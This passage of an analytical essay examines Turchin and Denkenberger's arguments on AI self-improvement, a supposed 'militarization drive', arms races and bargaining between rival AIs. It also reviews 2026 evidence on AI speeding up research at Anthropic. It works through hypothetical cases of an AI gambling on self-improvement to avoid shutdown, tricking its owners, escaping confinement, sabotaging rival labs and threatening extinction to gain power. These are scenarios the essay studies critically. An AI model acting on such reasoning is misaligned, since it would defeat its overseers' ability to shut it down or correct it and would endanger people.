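Here p₁ is the chance that it can take over as it is, p₂ is the chance that it can take over after extensive self-improvement, and p₃ is the chance that it survives the process.

Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of taking over now and an 80% chance if it survives improving itself, but only a 30% chance of surviving. Its overall chance of taking over if it tries to improve itself first is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, so it doesn't try. If a safer method raises its chance of survival to 50%, the overall chance becomes 40% and it goes ahead. The two options are equal when the chance of survival is 37.5%.

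Suppose the survival chance is 30% again, but the AI's owners plan to shut it down next month. If the AI could finish improving itself before then, the plan might reduce p₁ to 10% and leave the other side at 24%. The AI would now go ahead, although self-improvement is just as dangerous as before. This arithmetic underlies the authors' view that a threatened AI takes bigger risks.

Accounting for Salib's concern requires one more factor, because an AI can survive the process but end up with different goals. If there is a 60% chance that its goals stay the same, the 40% in the second case drops to 24%, and the AI holds back again. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. An AI whose owners are already improving it may have little reason to take the risk itself.

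### Thirty doublings

How much could all of these improvements amount to? The authors' table has separate columns for each stage of AI. Multiplying the entries for young AI, with the lowest figure for extra hardware, gives:

- 3 × 10⁵ for hardware
- 10¹⁵ for learning
- 2 × 10⁴ for code, including improvements to the way the AI improves itself
- 10⁹ for subgoals, outside resources and extra AIs combined

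The product is 6 × 10³³, or 6 × 10³⁶ if extra hardware contributes a factor of a million instead of 1,000. Turchin and Denkenberger put the total at around 10³³ and said that nobody should take it as a meaningful prediction. There is good reason to agree, because their entries for an AI on an isolated computer multiply to about 10¹⁵, yet elsewhere they guess that such an AI could become only 10 to 1,000 times more capable. The 10¹⁵ also includes a factor of 1,000 for extra AIs, although they say that an isolated AI would find it difficult to copy itself.

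They also made an estimate that they considered very conservative. It leaves out recursion and assumes that each of the about 30 sublevels gives only one doubling before gains stop. Thirty doublings make 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, from which they concluded that an AI starting at the level of one person would end up equal to a billion people. They argued that this would exceed all of humanity combined, because most people aren't scientists. They called this a mild form of superintelligence.

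The answer depends almost entirely on two assumptions, how large each gain is and how many of the gains are independent.

| Gain at each level | Total with 30 independent levels | Total with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 17 | 2.6 |
| 1.2 times | 240 | 6 |
| 1.5 times | 190,000 | 58 |
| 2 times | 1.07 billion | 1,024 |

The second row is based on a real case. Turchin and Denkenberger mention that compilers, which translate code into instructions for a machine, gain about 20% from optimizing their own code and then level off. If that were typical of every level, the AI would end up 240 times better than a person. That is far less than a billion times better, but it could still be very dangerous.

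Independence is harder to defend. Faster chips and additional chips both give an AI more calculations, so an AI that already has enough of one may get little from the other. The authors cite a 2011 study of search programs, which they read as showing that the benefits of more processors and faster processors multiplied. But both are hardware improvements, so the study doesn't show whether hardware gains multiply with gains from better subgoals or more money.

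It is also unclear what has become a billion times larger. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a rule of thumb that a chess program examining a million positions can look about 13 moves ahead, and one examining a billion can look about 19 ahead, so a thousandfold increase in calculation deepens the search by only about half. They suggest measuring improvement by the odds of winning, so that an AI ten times better wins ten games for every one it loses. On chess's Elo scale, odds of ten to one correspond to 400 points, and odds of a billion to one to about 3,600. An AI that far ahead would almost never lose to one person, but that doesn't mean it could outthink a billion people working together. Turchin and Denkenberger move from the first meaning to the second without an argument.

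### Limits on a single program

Yampolskiy (2015) had collected many of the objections to self-improvement three years earlier, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Some of the limits he described are physical, since computers need matter and energy. Others come from the problems themselves. Checkers has a complete solution, so a perfect player can't get any better, and some mathematical problems have no general solution however clever the solver is.

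The most practical limits concern mistakes and testing. Small bugs that are harmless at first could accumulate from one version to the next, like mutations, until the program breaks down or can no longer evaluate its successors. An AI would also need to test for intelligence above its own, which nobody knows how to do. It might not even understand itself. Yampolskiy points out that a squirrel's brain can't understand a squirrel's brain, and each improvement might make it harder for an AI to understand its own workings.

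He also says that a compiler working on its own code might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. Matt Mahoney reached a similarly discouraging mathematical result, that the complexity of the *n*th version of a self-improving program is at most proportional to the logarithm of *n*. The thousandth version could therefore be only about three times as complex as the tenth.

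In the paper, Yampolskiy offers a short proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible, because a program that can write a better program could already solve whatever the better one solves. The proof fails because it leaves out how long the work takes. If an AI needs a year to write a program that then finds a new antibiotic every day, it has improved in every sense that matters. Yampolskiy didn't rest his conclusion on the proof, and he thought we are probably very far from the real limits. A process that eventually stops could still produce something that looks superintelligent to us.

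Most of these objections are about a single program that rewrites itself. Yampolskiy also described "indirect" self-improvement, in which people and AI systems develop better AI together. He hesitated to call this self-improvement because the scientists themselves weren't getting better. Turchin and Denkenberger avoided this problem by treating the AI and the people who work on it as one unit.

The American engineer Eric Drexler took the idea much further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could speed up AI research without any agent that rewrites itself. Many specialized systems would each do part of the work, such as proposing designs, writing code and running tests. The technology as a whole would improve recursively, but no single system would need goals beyond its own task, and none would face a threat from a successor it had created. Yampolskiy's paper had already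 included the idea of indirect improvement, and *Levels* also came before Drexler's work, but Drexler made the idea the center of a full account of how AI might develop.

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought divided the process differently in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the first type, AI improves only software. In the second, it also improves chip design, and in the third, it takes over chip manufacture as well. These types correspond loosely to the code, learning and hardware levels in the older model. But Davidson and his colleagues focused on feedback loops, asking for each type whether better AI would speed up the next improvement enough to keep progress accelerating. *Levels* describes some of these loops, but its estimate of a billion leaves them out, so it gives a final amount without indicating how long it would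 take to reach.

### AI research at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence available by late 2026 on how much AI speeds up AI research is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff and the use of AI. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear specifications.

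The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny explains that this could mean the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

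A faster pace alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident the change wasn't due to faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

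Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the true share is less than half. Researchers need computers to try out their ideas, and if AI gives them more ideas to try, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research compute stays the same, labor has to become 3.5 times as productive to double the rate of progress, but a doubling of labor is enough if compute doubles too. Ignoring the extra compute would therefore overstate AI's contribution.

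Like the estimate of 2³⁰, Tadepalli's formula multiplies the separate gains together, but each input has an exponent below one, and the exponents add up to one. Doubling both inputs therefore doubles the result, while the method in *Levels* would quadruple it. With thirty inputs whose exponents also added up to one, doubling every input would give a factor of two instead of a billion. The comparison isn't exact, because the formula describes the speed of research and *Levels* describes the ability of an AI, but it shows how much the estimate of a billion depends on the assumption that every gain counts in full.

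Outsiders can't check much of METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The company had also been more cautious in public than in private. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said an overall figure above two was plausible, but thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

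Anthropic also has an early warning threshold for the risks of automating its research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Figures for output are larger and harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR concluded from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though he was writing for himself and some of his colleagues disagreed. His estimate assumes that a line of code is still as good and as concise as before. If AI writes longer or worse code than people do, the true effect is smaller.

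Turchin and Denkenberger were right that organizations would come first. AI already seems to do a good deal of the work at Anthropic, but in June METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Turchin and Denkenberger gave no dates for their guess that such organizations could bring a thousandfold gain, so a doubling of the pace neither confirms nor refutes it. Their view that human thought limits the process may be becoming less true. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

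They also claimed that learning alone might be enough to make an AI dangerous. Their evidence in 2018 was AlphaZero, which had become better than any human player after several hours of playing against itself. Since then, AI systems have learned to do far more than play board games. The research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data that hadn't been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models didn't have to break out and rewrite their own code to improve in this way.

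The claim that learning is enough without recursion is getting harder to test, though. Anthropic now uses its models to help build the next ones, which meets the authors' definition of recursive self-improvement if the company is the thing that improves. This also weakens two of the safeguards they proposed, keeping an AI away from its source code and from expert knowledge of AI design, because a company that wants help with AI research has to give its models both. Tadepalli argues that his analysis supports regulating research compute instead, which would slow the whole organization whether its ideas came from people or from AI.

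## The argument that any ambitious AI would arm itself, 2018

*Levels* is about how a young AI would become more capable. In their chapter on military AI, Turchin and Denkenberger concluded that such an AI would also build weapons to deal with anyone who might get in its way, even if its makers had given it a kind or harmless purpose. They called this tendency the militarization drive.

### The argument in four steps

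Turchin and Denkenberger don't number their premises, but the argument comes down to this:

1. The AI has goals that cover the whole planet or have no limit, or it needs to exist for a very long time.
2. Others could stop it, or may become able to.
3. It can't rely on agreements to hold them back.
4. It therefore needs the means to defeat them, whatever its final goal is.

The antibiotic AI from earlier meets the first condition, because there is always another antibiotic to look for. It also has many potential enemies. Its owners may switch it off, so it has to trick them or find a flaw in the software that confines it. States have armies and nuclear weapons. Even if the AI used tiny robots to disarm those weapons without hurting anyone, a nuclear power would still see this as an act of war.

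Other research teams may be about to launch AIs. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that stopping them would probably be more urgent than disarming states, because another AI would be a much harder opponent. The first AI might erase the teams' hard drives, put errors in their code, or frighten researchers with late-night phone calls. If a rival AI is already running, the first AI has to deal with it directly.

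They also include enemies that may not exist, such as a rival built later or an alien AI in space. This makes the second premise almost impossible to refute, since even an AI that controlled the Earth would have something to prepare for. But a remote possibility normally justifies only a small precaution, and would justify an enormous one only if the AI's goals were so large that a tiny chance of losing everything outweighed any present sacrifice.

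The first premise limits the argument to ambitious AIs. Turchin and Denkenberger say that an AI that doesn't aim to dominate the world can be ignored because it would probably have little effect on the world. Their own classification contradicts this, because it includes viruses with narrow AI that could end civilization without any such aim.

Turchin and Denkenberger give the third premise the least support, although the whole argument depends on it. Most of what they say about agreements is in a short passage on two friendly AIs.

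### What counts as a weapon

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, had already argued nearly the opposite. They thought even a malevolent AI would be very unlikely to use military force against people unless everything else had failed, because armed force is hard to hide. The AI would do better to go unnoticed. It could sell cheap services to companies until it controlled much of the economy, lobby legislatures, or turn governments against one another.

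Turchin and Denkenberger answered by redefining militarization in their chapter as creating "instruments able to kill the opponent or change his will without negotiations", together with a strategy for winning world domination. They based this on the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who treated war as a way of using power to get what one wants from an opponent. On this view, the instruments can include fake news and cyberattacks as well as tanks and bombs. The secretive AI that Pistono and Yampolskiy described would therefore also count as militarized.

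This makes the last step of the argument true almost by definition, because anything an AI uses to overcome opponents who won't come to terms counts as a weapon in this sense. The first three premises are still claims about the world, and any of them could be false. The argument also requires an AI that aims to defeat its enemies, not just survive them. An AI that hides copies of itself on a thousand computers may be very hard to destroy, but it hasn't gained any power to kill or coerce anyone.

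The broad definition causes more trouble when Turchin and Denkenberger discuss consequences. They warn of nuclear war and of doomsday weapons, devices capable of destroying the world that an AI might build for blackmail. These are weapons in the ordinary sense, and an AI might seek stolen passwords without seeking weapons of this kind.

Turchin and Denkenberger connect the two by arguing that a young AI is weak and has to use crude methods. They say an AI with advanced nanotechnology could probably take over without killing anyone. The danger from ordinary weapons is therefore greatest when an AI is strong enough to cause a catastrophe but too weak to take over without one.

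### Why good intentions might not help

Turchin and Denkenberger thought a benevolent AI would have much the same reasons to arm itself as a paperclip maximizer. It can't protect people from other AIs unless it can reach all of them, and if it doesn't take over the world, a worse AI may. In the classification, they say that a benevolent AI in its early stages would behave almost exactly like one that wanted only paperclips or smiles, because neither would have had time to start on its final goal. It might choose gentler methods, but only if they didn't endanger its success.

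An AI might also kill people for their own good. If it judges actions only by their expected results, it may accept some deaths now for a much better future. Turchin and Denkenberger give the extreme example of an AI that threatens to exterminate humanity unless it is given power. They say the threat could be worth making even if the AI had to carry it out in 99% of cases. That would be true only if success were more than 99 times as good as extinction is bad. An AI might well believe this if it puts no upper limit on how good the future could be, but it would not make the threat if it set such a limit or refused to threaten people with extinction at all.

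Their historical examples are Christianity, a religion of love whose followers built empires and fought one another, and Soviet communism, which promised workers a better life but spent much of the country's wealth on arms. These examples show that good aims don't prevent wars, but they are weaker evidence about an AI. A government's leaders and aims change over the decades, whereas Turchin and Denkenberger themselves list protecting its goals from change as one of an AI's convergent goals.

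This conflicts with Turchin and Denkenberger's claim that an AI's values would drift towards war. They reason that an AI will tend to use tools it has already tested, so one that is better at violence than at negotiation will choose violence. They compare this to a military-industrial complex that lobbies for more military action. But an AI that guards its goals should notice such a habit and correct it. They reply that foresight is not enough when there are several rivals. Manhattan Project scientists warned of a nuclear arms race in 1945 but did not prevent it.

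A more convincing version of the worry requires no change in the AI's values. Suppose the antibiotic AI finds it sensible every year to spend 90% of its computing power on defense and leave most of its research until the world is safer. It still wants antibiotics, but the world never gets safer. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI putting off its good works in this way until it has conquered much of the universe, or until the universe is nearly dead.

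Turchin and Denkenberger extend the argument to AIs that don't maximize anything. Such an AI might have a loose collection of aims, as a person does. In a contest for survival, however, it must either lose or temporarily behave like a maximizer whose only aim is to win. It can easily recognize victory and roughly measure its progress by the resources it controls, so it has something definite to maximize. They compare this to civilians putting on uniforms in wartime.

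The argument is that selection will leave only the AIs that fight, whatever AIs want at first. It works if the contest has one winner and no safe place for anyone else. Costa Rica has survived without an army since 1948 because its neighbors and allies have not treated the world as that kind of contest.

### The gap between the first AI and the second

The likelihood of a war between AIs depends partly on how soon a second AI follows the first. Turchin and Denkenberger estimated this gap twice. In the military chapter, they imagined 1,000 teams whose dates of success are scattered at random over one year, and gave a median of around eight hours. In the classification, they assumed about 100 teams spread over two years, and gave a median of about seven days.

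If *n* teams are spread uniformly and independently over a period *T*, the average gap between the first and second is

T / (n + 1)

With 1,000 teams spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, the average gap is 8.75 hours. With 100 teams over 730 days, it is 7.2 days. The authors call their figures medians, but the figures are close to these averages. The true medians are lower, at about six hours and five days, because a few long gaps raise the averages.

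The chance that the leader is ahead by more than some length of time *x* is

(1 − x/T)ⁿ

With 100 teams over two years, the chance of a lead longer than 30 days is (1 − 30/730)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.5%. The chance is much higher if only a few of the teams are serious contenders.

| Teams spread over two years | Average gap | Chance of a lead over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 1.5% |
| 10 | 66 days | 66% |
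| 5 | 122 days | 81% |

Turchin and Denkenberger counted about 100 groups trying to build AGI, but only around ten "main players" like Google. They also admitted that most of the 1,000 teams in their other example were working on narrow AI. A small group with little money is less likely than Google to finish first, so treating all 100 groups as equal makes the lead look too short. With ten real contenders, a lead of more than a month becomes more likely than not.

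The gap could also shorten again because teams copy one another's methods and may reach the same point at about the same time. A team that hears about a rival's success may also launch its own AI before it is ready. Turchin and Denkenberger give two examples of close races: Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone within hours of each other, and the Soviet probe Luna 15 tried to bring back samples from the Moon during the Apollo 11 mission. But people remember these races because they were so close, and we can't tell from them how often the winner was years ahead.

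How much a lead in days matters also depends on the speed of takeoff. If an AI doubles its abilities every day, a seven-day lead makes it 128 times as capable as a follower on the same path. If it doubles them once a year, a 122-day lead makes it only about 1.26 times as capable. Turchin and Denkenberger recognized this and contrasted Bostrom, who expected the leader to pull further ahead, with Yampolskiy, who gave reasons to think progress might slow and let the others catch up.

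The timing estimate therefore doesn't establish that several AIs would fight for control of the world, which would require either a slow takeoff or many teams with nearly equal chances. With a handful of teams and a fast takeoff, the more likely conflict is between one AI and everyone else. The drive to militarize could persist in both cases, since the first AI would still want to stop the other teams from finishing theirs. But the authors expected evenly matched AIs to invest more in destructive hardware than an AI far ahead of its rivals, which could rely more on subtle ways of changing what they do.

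### Why rivals might make a deal

Even if several AIs appeared at once, they would not necessarily fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever go to war when war harms both sides and they could agree on the likely result without fighting. His model is about states, but it applies to any two rivals who can compare what they would get from war and from a settlement.

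Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and the war costs them *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ. A can expect *p* − *c*ₐ from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*ᵦ. If neither likes or dislikes risk, both prefer any peaceful settlement that gives A a share between

p − cₐ and p + cᵦ

If two equal rivals would each lose 0.2 by fighting, war is worth 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3, to each. Both are therefore better off with any split that gives each between 0.3 and 0.7. Fearon's example is a $100 prize and a war that costs each side $20. Neither side should accept less than $30, but any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31 is better for both than fighting.

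The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side likes to gamble, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon thought that rivals could usually get around an indivisible prize, for example with side payments or by taking turns. Robert Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes don't remove the range of acceptable bargains.

Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational states might fail to reach such a bargain even if one exists. They may have private information about their strength or determination and a reason to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

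Hidden information matters more when war does less damage. Suppose each of two equal AIs thinks it has a 55% chance of winning. If each expects to lose 0.2 by fighting, each will accept a share of 0.35, so many divisions would satisfy both. If each expects to lose only 0.02, each wants at least 0.53. The two demands add up to 1.06, and no deal is possible until one of the AIs corrects its estimate. In Fearon's model, these losses are measured relative to what the winner gains. For an AI that wants to fill the universe with antibiotics, the destruction of a few cities or data centers could be a very small loss.

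Promises are hardest to trust when power is shifting quickly. Suppose A and B are equal today, but A will have a 90% chance of victory after another month of self-improvement. A could then demand everything, because B would expect to lose more by fighting than by surrendering. A might promise B a permanent share of 0.4 in return for peace, and B would prefer that to the 0.3 it can expect from war today. But nothing forces A to keep the promise next month, so B has a reason to attack now. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down, and a hard takeoff would be about as large and rapid as a shift could be.

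Fearon's model therefore weakens the third premise without refuting it. Turchin and Denkenberger can't infer war from conflicting goals alone. They also have to show that AIs would hide information or break their word. The danger of war is greatest when AIs are improving quickly or have little to lose by fighting.

The model gives more support to arming than to war. If A builds enough weapons to raise *p*, its chance of victory, from 0.5 to 0.6, the range of acceptable shares moves from 0.3–0.7 to 0.4–0.8, and A can ask for more without fighting. If B does the same, the range returns to 0.3–0.7, and both have spent resources on weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger had this in mind when they wrote that an AI might arm itself to increase its bargaining power.

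A peaceful bargain also might not be good for people. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled an AI that acts in several regions of a universe and can use resources from one region in another. In their simplest example, each region is a string of bits, which the AI can burn for energy or set to 1. If it doesn't care about one region and has enough use for energy elsewhere, it burns all or nearly all of that region's bits. They concluded that an AI would trade with people only as long as it gained more from trade than from taking what it wanted by force.

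Fearon's formula gives a similar answer. If an AI has a 99% chance of defeating humanity but would lose the equivalent of 1% of what is at stake by fighting, it won't accept less than 98%, which leaves people with 2% at most.

Trade may be much more attractive than a takeover to an AI that is not yet much more powerful than all of humanity. It could earn money lawfully and buy the computers it wants, while a failed takeover might get it shut down. Even planning a takeover is risky, since any ally it recruits could reveal the plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that cooperation is a reasonable expectation with an AI at this stage. Turchin and Denkenberger quote Benson-Tilsen and Soares's condition for trade in support of the militarization drive, but the model offers little insight into war between AIs. It can include other agents only by assuming that the AI can somehow predict what they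 will do.

### Two benevolent AIs

The hardest case for Turchin and Denkenberger's view is a pair of AIs that both want to help people. If their goals are identical, one can switch itself off. If their goals differ only slightly, the two can merge or cooperate. Problems arise when one suspects the other of lying about its goals.

Each AI could let the other read its source code. People can't do this with their minds, but two programs might be able to check that each will cooperate if the other does. This would help with both of Fearon's problems, because it would reveal hidden intentions and make promises believable. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a 2014 proposal for this from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites the same work for a related idea, that an AI might want to change its own goals so that it always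 honors contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it.

Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI could fake its source code. It might show its rival a peaceful program and run a different one, or keep a second copy somewhere else. They conclude that all sides have to arm unless they can all prove that they will cooperate.

A deal doesn't require that much certainty. Suppose the equal rivals from before agree to split everything evenly, so that each gets 0.5 if both are honest, and a side that is cheated gets nothing. War is worth 0.3, so an AI should accept the deal if it thinks the chance of cheating is below 40%. The code only has to be hard enough to fake that the AI's estimate stays below that level. But if war reduces each side's payoff by just 0.02, fighting is worth 0.48, and the AI should refuse if the chance of cheating is above 4%. The authors' pessimism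 is more reasonable when the stakes are huge compared with the losses from war.

If the AIs can't reach that level of trust, Turchin and Denkenberger expect something like the Cold War, with a truce and a growing stock of weapons. A war could start by accident and kill everyone as a side effect. Each AI might also build a doomsday weapon and promise to use it unless the other gives way. If their conditions contradict each other, disaster is certain unless one of them is bluffing. They compare this to a game of chicken in which both drivers throw away their steering wheels.

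An AI's concern for people could make matters worse, because its opponents could threaten those people to coerce it. In the classification, Turchin and Denkenberger describe an unfriendly AI that blackmails a friendly one by threatening to release a deadly virus. The threat would be pointless if neither AI cared about people.

### Whether AIs would seek power at all

Most of the recent criticism concerns instrumental convergence, the idea the chapter is based on. When Turchin brought up the chapter in a discussion of formal work on instrumental convergence, a reader replied that the chapter seemed to assume convergence was true and then apply it to military strategy. That is fair, since it is hard to see why weapons would be a convergent goal if power isn't one.

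Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together: that power may be useful for many goals, that AIs may therefore be likely to pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI might find weapons useful and still decide not to build them.

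Thorstad also criticizes a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, as he had in a 2024 working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Turner and colleagues take the rewards an AI gets in different situations and shuffle them among those situations. In at least half of the shuffles, the AI does best by keeping more options open. Being shut down leaves only one option, so most versions of the AI would avoid it.

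Thorstad replies by imagining a place called Dreamland, which the AI can never leave but which contains a huge number of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. By the same reasoning, most versions of the AI should choose to go there. Either they would, which gives us an easy way to keep AIs from doing harm, or we can't learn much about what an AI will do by counting its options.

He is also less worried than many others about AIs taking their instructions too literally. He asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer is some evidence that the model understands what people mean, but a good answer in conversation is weak evidence of what an AI would do with power and something to gain.

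Turchin and Denkenberger could reply to the bank robbery example that an AI with scruples will lose to one without them. The number of teams matters again here, because restraint may be dangerous for the first AI if it has rivals a few days behind it, but an AI that is four months ahead and improving quickly can probably keep some scruples safely.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea of convergence. He treats an AI as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of results, and he proves that an AI with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer power in some of the senses he defines. He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power would always predict which one such an AI is more likely to choose.

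His proof uses a choice that can be illustrated with four possible outcomes. The AI can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to a half and leave the others at a sixth each. An AI that only wants to avoid one outcome should rule it out, which guarantees success, whereas the other option would succeed only five times in six. An AI that wants just one outcome should raise its chance to a half, because ruling out another outcome would give it only a one-third chance. So neither option gives more power in a sense that suits both AIs.

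An AI deciding whether to build weapons faces a similar choice. Weapons may protect it against a few disasters, but it could lose trading partners and time by building them. Without knowing the AI's goals, we can't always say whether it would build them.

Tarsney thinks convergence is most useful for predicting what an AI will do when it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which almost any goal would make attractive. It may be relatively uninformative in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. This is awkward for Turchin and Denkenberger, whose chapter is largely about a world with rivals. Tarsney also leaves open whether an AI that wants power for itself would usually want to take it from others. For example, if each person in a group of friends would accept anyone else's choice of pizza, each has complete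 power over the order. But one person's power does limit another's when they want different things and won't defer, as in the situation the chapter describes.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney and Thorstad both discuss, argued in 2024 that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubted that power is one of them. He found that an AI might tend to keep its options open, but disempowering people could close some off by leaving fewer agents to interact with. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies with an argument that doesn't depend on choosing goals at random. It treats people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goals are, because an AI that can't continue can't achieve them. This gives an AI a reason to avoid being overridden, but whether it would go to war to prevent it depends on how large that disadvantage is compared with the disadvantages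 of fighting.

Turchin and Denkenberger end their chapter with four peaceful alternatives, which show how hard their argument is to escape. People could ban AI. They could build an "AI nanny", an internationally controlled superintelligence that doesn't improve itself and stops anyone from creating dangerous AIs. But a nanny that can stop people without their consent is armed under the chapter's definition. People could also create thousands or millions of AIs that balance one another, which would work only if the AIs could keep the peace. Finally, they could design AIs that don't change their goals or invent new subgoals. The authors admit that this would protect people only from the AIs built that way, and that others might gain an advantage by ignoring the restriction.

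## States, arms races and military AI, 2018 to 2026

In the second half of their chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger argued that the militarization drive, which gives an AI a reason to acquire weapons, would coincide with armies' own reasons to acquire AI. They expected governments to automate more and more of their defenses, and the first very powerful AI would probably belong to a military that had designed it to take over the world.

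### An AI with helpful owners

Turchin and Denkenberger began by comparing two AIs. One rebels against its owners early on and has to improve itself while it escapes. These tasks conflict, because an escaping AI should be small, quick and alert to its surroundings, while an AI that is rebuilding itself gets bigger and has to concentrate on its own code. The other AI has owners who want it to become powerful. It has fewer enemies, and people can restart it if a change to its code makes it freeze. If many teams are working at once, the AI with helpful owners should progress faster.

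Turchin and Denkenberger then asked which owners would most help an AI gain power over the outside world. Owners who wanted it for "exotic math problems" would have little reason to help. The strongest reason would belong to people who wanted to dominate the world, most likely people in the military or with a military mindset.

Armies already had drones, and Turchin and Denkenberger expected AI to take over military logistics, targeting, communications and strategic planning, and eventually dealings with political leaders. They relied here on a 2017 report from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch research institute.

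The argument's weak point is its focus on military owners, since other owners could help an AI too. A company that hopes to sell AI to a billion people also wants it to be as capable as possible, and will supply the computers and engineers. Turchin and Denkenberger partly saw this, since they thought a company like Google might be the best place for such a project and wrote that business was ahead of government in AI design. They answered that governments could take over what companies had built. Armies had rarely paid for basic research, but in the 1940s they seized on nuclear physics, rockets and computers and developed them quickly. Once the military value of AI was clear, a government might take control of civilian research, as the United States did at the start of the Manhattan Project.

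So the merger they predicted depends largely on what governments do to companies, and their argument about helpful owners doesn't settle that.

### Lem's two computers

Turchin and Denkenberger found an early version of the idea in Polish writer Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*. They translated a long passage and presented it as new to English readers, although an English edition had come out in 1974.

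One of Lem's characters reasons that when the nuclear arms race reaches its limit, the only thing left to improve will be the commanders' brains. Nobody can improve a human brain, so each side will build a strategic computer. As in chess, a machine that sees ten moves ahead always beats one that sees eight or nine, so each side must keep enlarging its own.

Each computer first demands to be made bigger. A better strategist also needs more information about the country and more influence over it. It may decide that factories should make more of a certain kind of steel and ask for loans to pay for it. The other side could take the lead while parliament debates the loans, so parliament will have to give up such decisions. In the end the Earth is a chessboard and people are the pawns. The character concludes that this game would be even more destructive than nuclear war, and that nuclear war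 would be preferable.

In Lem's story, people give up control one decision at a time, without any computer rebelling, and each decision is sensible because the other side is doing the same. This is a more plausible way for people to lose power than many of the escapes in the AI literature. But Turchin and Denkenberger admitted that, unlike Lem's race, the real one between the United States and China was driven more by companies than by governments. They attributed this to the decline of planned economies, which had left governments with less use for a giant computer, and to the long periods when few people believed in AI. Democracies also had no wish to replace their governments with an electronic brain.

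A similar plot appeared in a military publication in February 2026. Zweibelson (2026) begins *Strong Artificial Intelligence* with an imagined history in which the US government seizes OpenAI and similar systems in 2027. The American AI insists that only it can protect the country, and in May 2030 it takes full control of national defense. The Chinese AI responds within twelve hours. The two destroy each other and almost all advanced technology, setting humanity back to the seventeenth century. Zweibelson directs a strategy group at US Space Command. His notes mention neither Lem nor Turchin and Denkenberger, so he probably arrived at the story independently. His scenario suggests that people inside the American military now take the idea seriously, though it is not evidence that the events will happen.

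### Five jobs for a military AI

Much of the public debate in 2018 was about "killer robots", weapons that choose their own targets. Turchin and Denkenberger thought these might be the safest part of military AI. They listed five functions an advanced system would probably have and argued that each could cause a global catastrophe even if the AI never improved itself.

| Function | How it could fail |
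|---|---|
| Planning how to win a war | The AI is superb at games but a bad general, or it advises leaders to strike now or lose forever |
| Controlling drones, ships, missiles and troops | It passes on one wrong command to all of them |
| Nuclear early warning and retaliation | It raises a false alarm that people can't easily recognize as false |
| Designing and building weapons | It invents something far more dangerous than anyone asked for |
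| Cyberattacks | It provokes a real war, helps a dangerous leader win an election, or rewrites the goals of the enemy's AI |

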